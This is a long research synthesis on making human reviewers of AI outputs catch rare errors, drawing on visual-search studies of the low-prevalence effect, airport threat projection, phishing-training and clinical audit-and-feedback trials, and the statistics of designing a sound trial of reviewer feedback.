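Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), the only method that increased detection of rare targets was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common.

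In a procedure Chen and Howe describe, participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, of which 2% contained a target, and got no feedback on them. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images among these. Half the images in each block contained a target, and participants got feedback on every one. Participants then no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common. But they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, stayed about the same.

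Two later studies had better results with professionals. Chen and Howe report that bursts lowered the criterion and raised the sensitivity of both staff who screen for cervical cancer and newly trained airport screeners. In the airport study, threats were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over into the last set. But Chen and Howe warn that the benefit of a burst can fade within a few dozen images.

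Bursts in the same proportion would give each of the company's reviewers about 100 extra replies a month, half of them faulty. Using real replies would take less extra work. In the earlier example, 15% of refund replies contained a serious error, compared with under 1% of the rest, so reviewers could check the refund replies in one batch. In the meta-analysis, the shift in criterion shrank by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point increase in prevalence, so going from 2% to 15% would shrink it by about 0.7. However, errors would be even rarer in the remaining replies, and reviewers might miss more of them.

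### Feedback that stresses misses

Another way to make targets seem more common is to give false feedback. Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the images they had correctly cleared. Peltier and Becker report that participants then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms.

To copy this, the company would have to tell its reviewers that about 1,760 sound replies were faulty. Anyone who checked a few of those replies would stop believing the reports. An honest report can still open with the errors a reviewer approved and give them more weight in the score. No one knows whether this would lower the criterion as much as false feedback does.

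Making people slow down doesn't seem to help much. In one of the 2007 experiments, participants got "speeding tickets" when they answered too fast. They took longer but were no more accurate. Peltier and Becker (2017) suggest in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that the participants may have already stopped looking and were only waiting to answer.

The same paper reports four experiments on feedback about where people had looked. In the first, parts of a crowded picture lost their gray cover when participants looked at them, and accuracy (hits minus false alarms) was 64%, compared with 50% without the cover. In the second, parts turned gray after participants had looked at them, and accuracy was 43%, compared with 57% for the control group. People returned less often to places they had already seen, and may have missed things they had only glanced at. A third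 version also did harm, and the fourth experiment found no effect. The company should be careful about graying out the parts of a document that a reviewer has already opened.

Some misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target had been there but had answered too quickly, and could fix many of these mistakes if allowed to correct their last response. Other researchers could not repeat the result, and it seems to hold mainly for easy searches. A button that lets a reviewer take back an approval within a minute is still worth having because it takes so little effort to add.

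### Catch trials

Catch trials are known targets mixed into ordinary work. At the company, they would be seeded errors, used to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students looked for a letter among similar shapes. In the first, 102 students searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained the target. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained the target, and gave feedback only on those, students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or lower. Mixing in the extra displays worked about as well as showing them in a single burst halfway through.

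The benefit was narrow. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every added target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. An eye-tracking experiment may explain this result, because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had met most often and did not examine more of the display overall.

The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. The catch rate for the commonly planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. This gain did not differ significantly between students who got feedback on the planted targets and students who did not, so most of it seems to have come from the target appearing more often. Students who got feedback found more targets overall, but that average included the block without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because,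 without it, a planted target that someone misses can't change how common they think targets are.

Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team in which adding a water bottle as a frequent second target did not help people find a rare gun. By analogy, a queue full of spelling mistakes will not keep reviewers alert to wrong refund amounts. The company would have to seed every type of serious error it cares about, and seeding would not help reviewers catch types that nobody had thought of.

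It would also need many more seeded errors than it needs for measurement. Becker and colleagues added displays that raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, each reviewer at the company would need about 77 seeded errors a month on top of 250 real replies. At two minutes each, these would take the team just over 100 hours a month. If seeded errors made up about 5% of the queue, as in the Houston laboratory, real and seeded errors together would be only about 7% of what reviewers saw.

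#### Catch trials against double reading

That time might be better spent having a second person check the replies. Chen and Howe compared the two uses of time, with students as readers. Some images went through double reading, as in Australian breast screening, while others had only one first reader. The time saved was spent on extra images, all with a target, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Other students then reviewed anything the first reader had flagged.

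In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter. Catch trials probably raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and there was weak evidence that they improved sensitivity. The second experiment used blurred disks that looked more like tumors. Catch trials again probably raised the catch rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next but decided they could not recommend one.

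Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Chen and Howe's results also suggest why Becker and colleagues saw so few false alarms. A T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, but a blurred disk may remain doubtful. Catch trials may therefore help more with errors that are obvious once noticed, such as a reply addressed to the wrong customer, than with a debatable reading of the refund policy.

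Chen and Howe told participants that they had added the extra targets to make targets more common, and the criterion still fell. So the company would not have to hide why it seeds errors. Telling checkers how many errors to expect, without seeding any, may not work as well. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations affect search differently when they come from instructions instead of experience.

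### Threat projection at airports

Airports project fictional weapons onto X-ray images of bags as catch trials during real work. These give security officers immediate feedback and make threats seem more common. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied one airport, where officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

The best field evidence that projection improves detection is second-hand. Becker and colleagues report that Catchpole and colleagues found threat detection increased at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Officers also said the system made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as training or equipment, and Becker and colleagues note that the system's performance data are classified.

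Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers find, because some projected images look fake. Peltier and Becker cite a report in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of threats, but that figure comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable. Scores on projected images are more useful for comparing officers, since those who do well on them also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

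Tests with many errors can also help identify people who will struggle when errors are rare. In Peltier and Becker's study of individual differences among 141 students, accuracy when half the displays contained a target correlated at 0.67 with accuracy when 10% did. This supports the earlier suggestion to give extra seeded errors to reviewers whose scores look low, although 10% is five times the company's prevalence.

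### From X-ray images to text, code and logs

Reading is quite different from searching a picture. Baggage screeners often take only about six seconds per image and use color as a guide, since metal appears blue and many explosives orange (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). But a wrong refund amount looks just like a right one, so the reviewer has to compare it with the customer's order. Faulty code may look sound until someone runs it.

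The rise in the criterion is the part of the effect most likely to carry over to checking AI outputs, because every reviewer has to decide how much doubt justifies a flag. It also appears when people match faces or classify cells, where they judge one item instead of searching through many. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) include overlooked typos in their general account of why people miss things in plain view, so they at least expect reading and visual search to have something in common. Giving up early probably has an equivalent too, in that a reviewer who has opened 50 orders without finding a mistake may not open the next one.

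The finding that catch trials direct where people look is harder to apply. Seeded refund errors could teach reviewers to look at amounts, but they can't make a wrong amount stand out. For such errors, the company could check the work logs to see whether reviewers open fewer orders as a shift goes on.

Monitoring a running agent is different again, because the monitor watches a continuous stream for a pattern that unfolds over time. Standard search experiments use separate displays that last about two seconds, as *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* points out. Some older evidence suggests that the criterion behaves the same way in monitoring. Caruso and colleagues cite 1960s experiments in which people watched or listened for an occasional odd signal, and its rarity affected their criterion but not their sensitivity.

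Raters who choose the better of two answers should largely avoid the low-prevalence effect, because they usually pick a winner and don't have to give a rare "yes". This is consistent with a search experiment by Taylor and colleagues, described by Becker's team, in which the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item most like the target in every display. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking reviewers to mark the most doubtful sentence in each reply might improve their reading, but they would still have to decide whether to flag it.

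## Turning feedback into a change in how people review

Reviewers who accept that they miss too many errors still have to work out what to do differently, and a score alone doesn't help them much. *Electronic audit and feedback intervention with action implementation toolbox*, the protocol for a trial in Dutch intensive care units, uses the term "intention–behavior gap" for a failure to act on a decision to improve. A reviewer who learns that they caught 60% of errors may want to catch more but still read the next reply the same way.

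An action plan addresses this gap with specific advice on what to do differently. Facilitation is a broader term for anything that makes it easier to respond to feedback, such as training in how to use the data or a meeting to set goals.

### Targets, plans and both together

In a 2014 analysis, Ivers and colleagues compared trials by whether the feedback came with an explicit target, an action plan, both or neither.

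| | Estimated gain in points | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Target without an action plan | 11 | 5 |
| Action plan without a target | 17 | 32 |
| Both | 23 | 4 |
| Neither | 18 | 57 |

The best and worst results rest on very few comparisons, and the differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). All four comparisons that combined a target with a plan come from trials published by 2002, although the analysis also included later trials. An action plan alone did no better than having neither a plan nor a target, so the table doesn't show that plans always help, but it does give some reason to avoid setting a target without a plan. Ivers and colleagues think that people who want to reach a target also need to know the correct solution.

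The current Cochrane review found larger effects in trials with action plans and in trials with facilitation. It found no significant difference when recipients helped to write the plan. Joint planning may still help, but a company can reasonably start with an experienced reviewer's written advice, without first holding planning meetings.

### Three tests of helping people act

These findings come from comparing different trials. A few trials have tested the extra help directly, by giving everyone feedback and only some people the help.

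*Feedback GAP* (Ivers, Tu and colleagues, 2013) randomized 14 primary care clinics in Ontario with 53 physicians. Every six months for two years, each physician got a report that covered their patients with diabetes or heart disease and compared the physician with the top 10% of participants. In half of the clinics, physicians also got a one-page worksheet for setting a goal and writing an if-then plan, which names a situation and the action it should trigger. For example, if a patient with diabetes has had no blood pressure reading for six months, then the nurse takes one before the appointment.

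The worksheet made no difference to the main outcomes. After two years, average systolic blood pressure was 128 in both groups, and cholesterol was almost identical. The average score for giving patients the recommended tests and prescriptions was 72% with the worksheet and 70% without it, an adjusted difference of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.9). Blood sugar control was slightly better in the worksheet group, but that was one of many secondary outcomes.

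Only 10 of the 22 physicians who got the worksheet filled it in, and five of those did so only once. Half of the goals they set described a result, such as more patients with controlled blood pressure, rather than an action they would take. Many practices also had nobody assigned to search the records for patients who needed attention. The comparison group may have done some planning too, because partway through the trial the form for claiming education credits gained questions about what physicians would change and how. About half of the physicians in each group returned at least one form.

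The Dutch trial, reported in *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox* (Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues, 2019), gave 21 intensive care units a dashboard that showed how well they managed patients' pain and included a page for planning improvements. In 11 units the page was blank. In the other 10 it came with a "toolbox", a list of likely obstacles with suggested actions and materials for carrying them out, so staff didn't have to invent a plan themselves. The table shows the share of patient-shifts (one patient during one eight-hour shift) that met each standard before the trial and at the end of its six months. The third row covers only shifts in which staff measured pain, and the last row covers only those with an unacceptable pain score.

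| | With toolbox | Without toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate pain management overall | 59.8% to 74.5% | 69.3% to 74.1% |
| Staff measured pain at least once | 67.5% to 83.1% | 79.3% to 82.7% |
| No unacceptable pain score | 87.1% to 86.9% | 85.2% to 87.4% |
| Staff measured again within an hour of a bad score | 14.3% to 24.7% | 18.6% to 23.7% |

Overall, the toolbox units improved by about 15 points and the others by about 5 (p = 0.049). But the toolbox units started almost 10 points lower, and both groups finished at about 74%, so some of the extra gain may reflect greater room to improve or regression to the mean. Staff also measured pain more often without clearly reducing it. At the hypothetical company, the equivalent would be reviewers opening more customers' orders but catching no more errors.

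Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions*, compared the actions planned by units with and without the toolbox. About a third of the actions planned without the toolbox involved checking the data or exploring possible solutions, compared with about a sixth of those planned with it. Units with the toolbox planned a median of eight actions that would directly change practice, compared with five in the other units. They completed four, compared with three, but that difference could be due to chance. Some units without the toolbox said they had run out of ideas. Eight of the 11 units without the toolbox planned an announcement at a staff meeting, while eight of the 10 with it planned a reminder in the electronic patient record.

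The third test had the least encouraging result. *Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions* (Stanworth, Walwyn and colleagues, 2022) reports two linked trials, known as AFFINITIE, each with about 135 British hospital organizations. One trial covered transfusions around surgery, and the other covered transfusions for patients with blood cancers and related disorders. All the hospitals took part in a national audit whose standard report ran to about 50 pages.

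The researchers tested two improvements, and each hospital got one, both or neither. The first was a better report, with explicit goals, specific recommendations and a short version of at most six pages. The second was better support, with a web toolkit for sharing the results, setting goals and planning changes, and a phone call to explain the toolkit. The table gives the share of patients whose transfusions were all appropriate a year later.

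| | Standard | Improved | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: report | 18.4% | 17.6% | −1 (−7 to 4) |
| Surgery: support | 18.1% | 18.0% | 1 (−5 to 6) |
| Blood disorders: report | 74.4% | 71.4% | −4 (−10 to 1) |
| Blood disorders: support | 73.9% | 72.1% | −1 (−6 to 5) |

Neither attempted improvement helped in either trial. The surgical figures are low partly because the panel that defined "appropriate" chose a strict standard. About one hospital in five never downloaded its report, although its own staff had collected the data. Among hospitals with access to the toolkit, 87% in the surgical trial and 73% in the other logged in at least once.

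### Unused or ineffective?

These disappointing results could mean that help with planning doesn't work or that too few people used it, and the Feedback GAP trial can't show which. If the worksheet affected only the 45% of physicians who filled it in, the top of the confidence interval for recommended care (4.9 points) would allow a gain of about 11 points among them. Ivers and colleagues found no clear improvement when they analyzed those 10 physicians separately, but 10 are too few to rule out a benefit.

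Lack of use explains less of the transfusion results. About 80% of hospitals downloaded their reports, so a large benefit among them would have shown up in the average. But the hospital's transfusion team downloaded the report and then had to pass it on to the doctors who order blood, and we can't tell from the trials how many of those doctors saw it. The trials also don't rule out a small benefit. Most of the confidence intervals extend to gains of 4 to 6 points, which is more than the median gain of 2.7 points from feedback itself in the Cochrane review.

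The intensive care trial had the best result and the most committed participants. Only 21 of the 82 units invited took part, and each had to set up an improvement team that would spend four hours a month on the work, according to the trial's protocol. The researchers visited every unit at the start and phoned every four to six weeks. The trial also supplied the actions, whereas busy physicians in Feedback GAP were asked to write their own. The three trials differ in too many ways to show which of these things mattered.

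If half the staff ignore a worksheet, it has failed from the company's point of view, even if it helped the people who used it. What the company should do next depends on the reason. If reviewers never filled in their plans, the company should give them time to do so or write the plans for them. If they carried out their plans and still missed errors, they need different plans.

### What facilitation has meant in practice

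The Cochrane finding on facilitation is hard to act on because the term covers many strategies. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions* (Sykes, Rosenberg-Yunger and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 trials from the review that added facilitation to feedback. It counted 26 strategies, with a median of three in each program. One program only reminded clinicians, while another spent 30 hours on meetings, visits, local champions and small trials of new ways of working.

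Total time ranged from 15 minutes to 30 hours, and the number of sessions from one to 42. A typical program took about two hours over three sessions, mostly in person, but many trials did not report these details. Only 46 of the 104 trials described both how people looked for the causes of poor performance and how they chose actions to address it. Choosing actions that fit the causes is one of the main reasons to have a facilitator.

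At the company, a facilitator would need 80 hours to spend two hours with each of the 40 reviewers, but only eight to spend two hours with each of four groups of ten. We can't tell from the review whether individual sessions would be ten times as useful. Group sessions make sense when many reviewers miss the same kind of error, while individual sessions suit people with unusual problems.

### Fake phishing emails and instant feedback

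The closest large test of seeded errors with instant feedback comes from computer security. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate real attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. These emails are the seeded errors. Anyone who clicks has missed one and is taken straight to a page of advice.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analyzed a randomized trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee got one of ten fake emails. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page with either static text or an exercise with questions, and the advice was either general or specific to the email they had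 clicked.

Training lowered the share of employees who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email and other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). If the same odds ratio applied to missed errors at the company, they would fall from 60 a month to about 56.

Click rates depended much more on the choice of email than on the training. The table shows six of the ten emails, with the lowest and highest click rates among the four training groups for each.

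| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Across all groups, click rates ranged from 1.8% for the password email to 30.8% for the one about vacation. An employer that sent the vacation email one month and the password email the next would have seen its click rate fall sharply even if no one had learned anything. Similarly, if the company's seeded errors became easier to find from one quarter to the next, its reviewers would seem to improve even if they hadn't.

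Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues think this is probably because people treat security as secondary to their real work. Fatigue seems less likely, because employees completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones. The training also reached few people at a time, since only those who clicked on that month's fake email received it. Yet 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months, so avoiding one fake email didn't mean an employee would avoid the next.

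#### Did interactive training work?

Employees who completed an interactive session were less likely to click later than employees who were offered one but did not complete it (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.90). Completing a static page made no clear difference (1.06, 0.98 to 1.15). Among employees assigned static pages, the odds of clicking were about 18% higher for each additional session completed, but only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions.

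The result for interactive training may be a selection effect, because employees chose whether to finish and those who did may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also have finished the static pages, where completion brought no benefit. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. Employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive session, but only had to reach a button at the bottom to complete a static page, so finishing the interactive session may have been a better sign that someone was careful.

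Comparing the groups as randomized avoids this problem. With all ten emails weighted equally, employees clicked 13.8% of the time without training, 12.1% with static pages and 12.0% with interactive ones. Assigning people to interactive rather than static training therefore made almost no difference. But so few people finished an interactive session that a real benefit among them would barely have changed the average. To find out whether interactive practice works, a company would have to give reviewers paid time to finish it.

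Other phishing studies are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees, in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. An earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. In a later and smaller study, Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails that warned people of consequences if they clicked again, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson.

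Reviewers might respond better than these employees, because checking is their job rather than an interruption to it. But the phishing trial may overstate how much people learned, because it counted clicks on fake emails and not how often employees distrusted real ones. The 1.7 points could reflect a lower criterion with no gain in sensitivity.

### A report for one reviewer

The company can avoid some of these failures by requesting one change in a report that takes a minute to read. This invented example is for a reviewer who received 36 seeded errors over three months.

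> **Your results for July to September**
>
> You caught 25 of 36 test errors, or 69%. With so few errors, your true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 82%. Our four best reviewers catch 80%. In September you flagged 25 of 245 sound replies, or 10%, which is within the 12% limit. You missed 6 of the 12 wrong refund amounts, and 5 of the 24 other errors. In one that you missed, a customer bought two jackets for $40 each and returned one, and the AI's reply promised a refund of $80. Our rule is to refund the price paid for the returned item, so the right amount was $40. You approved the reply without opening the order. From now on, if a reply contains a refund amount, open the order and check the amount against it before you approve the reply. You opened the order for 33 of your 60 refund replies last quarter. Please do it for every one in October. You will probably have about 20, and we have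 set aside ten extra minutes for them. Priya, who works on the same queue, will go through this with you on Tuesday. If you think we have the example wrong, tell her or press "Dispute".

The report covers one type of fault, although the reviewer missed five other errors. Ivers and colleagues suspected that physicians in Feedback GAP would have responded better to feedback on fewer, higher-priority measures. The change is also something the reviewer can do, unlike the goals of many physicians in that trial.

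The difference between missing 6 of 12 refund errors and 5 of 24 others could be due to chance. The work log gives the advice more support, because it shows that the reviewer approved many refund replies without opening the order. Before sending the report, the company should check that this was true of most of the six missed errors, since the advice would be wrong if the reviewer had opened all six orders.

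Writing 40 plans from scratch every quarter would be a lot of work. The company could write one step for each common type of fault, as the Dutch researchers did for pain management, and choose the one that fits each reviewer's results. The reviewer can explain why the step may not work in the conversation with Priya.

Even a modest improvement would be worth the effort. In the earlier example, 15% of refund replies contained a serious error, so this reviewer would see about three such replies a month. If the reviewer now misses half of them and the new step halves that number, about nine fewer wrong refunds would reach customers each year. This is only an illustration, because none of these trials tested such a report with people who check AI outputs.

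### When to change the task or the staffing

After a month, the company can check the work log to see whether the reviewer opened the orders. If the reviewer opened them but still approved wrong amounts, another reminder is unlikely to help. The reviewer may need practice with cases, or the orders may not show clearly which price applies. If the reviewer did not open them, Priya should ask why before anyone repeats the advice.

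Time is one likely reason. Opening an order and comparing the figures takes perhaps 30 seconds. For 20 refund replies a month, that adds ten minutes per reviewer, or just under seven hours for the whole team. A similar check on all 250 replies would add about 83 hours a month across the team, and the company would have to hire someone, shorten the queue or drop the request.

If most of the team would get the same report, the company should change the task. It could put the price paid next to the refund amount, or disable the "Approve" button until the reviewer has opened the order. The second option resembles the American trial that required clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions in the patient's record. Better still, software could compare the two amounts and block any refund that exceeds the price paid. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that money spent on technical protection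 against phishing, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, may do more good than training.

People who get feedback can't always make the changes it calls for. Practices in Feedback GAP were given a worksheet, but they needed someone to search their records. In the Dutch trial, no unit chose the toolbox's suggestion to give nurses more freedom to prescribe pain medication. Gude and colleagues think units may have avoided it because it would have upset the division of work between doctors and nurses. Reviewers likewise can't lower their own quotas or redesign the screen. When their missed errors point to a problem of that kind, the company should send the results to a manager with the authority and budget to fix it.

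## Testing whether the feedback works

If a company sends feedback reports to its weakest reviewers and then retests them, their scores will almost certainly rise, even if none of them read the reports. Comparing scores before and after feedback therefore can't show whether the feedback helped.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose all 40 reviewers at the hypothetical company have a true catch rate of 70%, and each gets 20 seeded errors. As before, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. On a bell curve, the lowest fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the eight lowest scorers will average about 56%. A manager sends those eight a report that has no effect. Next month their luck is no worse than anyone else's, so they average about 70%. They seem to have gained 14 points, more than twice the mean gain in the Cochrane review.

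Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time. The eight highest scorers would fall from about 84% to 70%, so a manager who had praised them might conclude that praise makes reviewers careless. *Moving the mean with feedback* (Linder, 2016) retells a story about an Israeli flight instructor who told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that criticism worked, because trainees almost always improved after he criticized a bad maneuver. Kahneman asked the officers to throw two coins at a target behind them. Those who missed by a lot on the first throw generally got closer on the second, and those who started close generally did worse.

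The problem is smaller when reviewers really differ, but it doesn't go away. If true catch rates also vary by about 10 points, the lowest eight will score about 50% and then rise to about 60% without any help.

A well-known American health program looked successful for this reason. In Camden, New Jersey, nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients who were often in hospital, and helped them get care and benefits after they went home. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomized 800 of them to the program or to usual care. Among patients in the program, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they joined and the six months after. But admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program's patients and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. All the patients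 had joined the trial during a hospital stay and had been in hospital at least one other time in the previous six months, so many were probably at an unusually bad point.

A company can estimate this effect from its own records. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at a period without any program, or at a control group. The company could take the two months before its first report, pick the lowest-scoring fifth in the first month, and see how much they improved in the second.

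Linder also describes a real effect that can look similar. Doctors who learn that they order fewer scans than their colleagues may feel free to order more. Good performers then get worse while poor ones improve, and the average stays the same. The spread of scores helps to distinguish this effect from chance. Chance alone puts different reviewers in the top and bottom places in the second month but leaves the scores as spread out as before, whereas the scores move closer together if good reviewers have relaxed and weak ones have improved.

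### Other reasons a team's average changes

A company that sends reports to everyone avoids selecting people when their scores are unusually low, but the average score can still change for reasons other than the feedback. In the American trial of peer comparison emails, unnecessary antibiotic prescribing fell by almost half even in the control practices. Linder, one of the researchers, attributes this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Reviewers can also improve with practice, as the raters in Jain and colleagues' study probably did.

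Changes in who does the scoring can hide real progress. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analyzed 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job candidates. One person scored recordings from every batch. A stricter colleague joined two months later and scored about half of each batch from then on, giving scores that were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. Average scores therefore looked flat, but when Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring, they found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They could adjust for this because both people had scored recordings from the same batches.

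The company's false-alarm rate likewise depends on which expert decides whether flags were correct. If a new expert takes over, the old and new experts should both judge the same few hundred replies so that the company can measure how much their judgments differ.

National health audits often make small changes to their reports and then watch for improvement, according to *Embedded trials within national clinical audit programmes*. The article says the effects are hard to judge because they are likely to be small and because other things also affect whether clinicians meet the standard.

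### A sound test

Random assignment solves most of these problems. The company could give reports to 20 of its reviewers, chosen at random, and none to the other 20. Practice, luck, the Hawthorne effect and changes in the AI would affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups too large to be chance would be due to the reports. If withholding reports seems unfair, the second group can start receiving them three months later. If everyone already gets a report, one group can keep the old version while the other tries a new one.

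The seeded errors must be equally difficult for both groups and in both periods. As the phishing trial showed, a change in difficulty can look like a change in skill. One solution is to write two sets, A and B. Half of each group gets A before the reports start and B afterward, and the other half gets B first. If one set is harder, it will affect both groups and both periods equally. The expert who rechecks flagged replies should not know which group a reviewer is in.

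The company should measure at least four outcomes:

- The catch rate on seeded errors is the main one.
- The false-alarm rate shows whether reviewers have become better at judging replies or only flag more of them.
- Time per reply is part of the cost. An extra 15 seconds on each of 10,000 replies adds about 42 hours a month.
- Staff turnover matters because a group's average rises if its weakest members leave.

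The analysis should include everyone assigned to get a report, whether or not they opened it, because people who open reports may already be more careful than people who don't.

Reviewers also talk to one another. If people in the feedback group pass on what they learn, the comparison group will improve too, and the reports will look less useful than they are. The company could prevent some of this by assigning whole teams instead of individuals, but that makes the test much less sensitive.

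### How many seeded errors, and how many reviewers

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 76%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every result were independent, each arm of the trial would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855

That is 43 seeded errors for each of 20 reviewers, or 860 in all, which the company could plant in just over two months. But results from the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers may be better at catching errors than others. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike one reviewer's results are. At an average catch rate of 70%, an ICC of 0.05 means that true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across reviewers.

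Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of seeded errors per reviewer. Dividing the total number of seeded errors by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. When each reviewer has 43 seeded errors, the design effect is 3.1, so 860 seeded errors give about as much information as 277 independent results.

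| Seeded errors per reviewer | Total for 20 reviewers | Equivalent number of independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 205 |
| 43 | 860 | 277 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 304 |
| 240 | 4,800 | 371 |
| No limit | No limit | 400 |

The last column cannot exceed the number of reviewers divided by the ICC, which is 20/0.05 = 400. Adding seeded errors measures each of the 20 reviewers more precisely, but it can't show how other reviewers would have responded. With 60 seeded errors each, the trial would have a 39% chance of detecting the six-point rise, and an unlimited number would increase that to only 48%.

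*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for this problem. The number of clusters in each arm (here, reviewers) must be larger than the number of independent results required multiplied by the ICC. The company would need more than 43 reviewers in each arm (860 × 0.05 = 43), but it has 20.

Their example shows how much the required sample size depends on the ICC. They were planning a trial to raise breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, with 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each arm. With an ICC of 0.005, they would have needed only 22 women per team. With an ICC of 0.07, no number of women per team would have been enough, and even with 189 per team the trial could reliably detect only a rise of 12 points or more. For training programs in the health professions, the ICC is typically between 0.01 and 0.10, according to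 *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The company would need about 74 seeded errors per reviewer at an ICC of 0.01, and more than 85 reviewers in each arm at 0.10.

Assigning whole teams makes the shortage worse, because each team then counts as one cluster. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that with five clusters in each arm, a trial can't have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations if the intracluster correlation (ICC) is above 0.019. For a catch rate of 70%, that effect would be about 11 percentage points.

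### Getting more from 40 reviewers

Measuring every reviewer before the trial lets the company remove much of the difference between reviewers from the comparison. If a reviewer caught 85% of seeded errors beforehand, the company can judge whether their later score is better or worse than expected. If the correlation between earlier and later scores is r, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the variance in later scores by 1 − r². With 60 seeded errors in each period and otherwise stable skill, r would be about 0.76, so the variance would fall by more than half.

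Baseline scores also guard against mistaken explanations. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On more complex trips, people's answers were already worse before they saw the AI's advice. This accounted for most of the reason they seemed to cope much worse with wrong advice on those trips, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the earlier answers.

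In a crossover trial, every reviewer works for one period with reports and one without, in random order. This compares each reviewer with themselves, so differences between people matter far less. But reviewers can't unlearn a rule that a report taught them. In the American antibiotic trial, clinicians who had received peer comparison emails still prescribed less a year after the emails stopped. A crossover therefore suits temporary help, such as an on-screen reminder to open the order, much better than teaching.

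A related design avoids some of this problem. Half the reviewers get feedback on refund errors and the other half on replies that disclose private information, and the company seeds both types of error in the work everyone checks. Each half is the comparison group for the other. Because everyone gets feedback, the Hawthorne effect should be similar in both halves. The test fails, however, if feedback on one type of error makes people more careful about both.

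The company could also run the trial with other companies, randomizing reviewers within each one. Three companies of the same size would together have 60 reviewers in each arm, enough to pass Hemming and colleagues' check.

| Design (ICC of 0.05) | Chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 76% |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers per arm, 60 seeded errors each | 39% |
| The same, with 60 more beforehand and adjustment for baseline | 73% |
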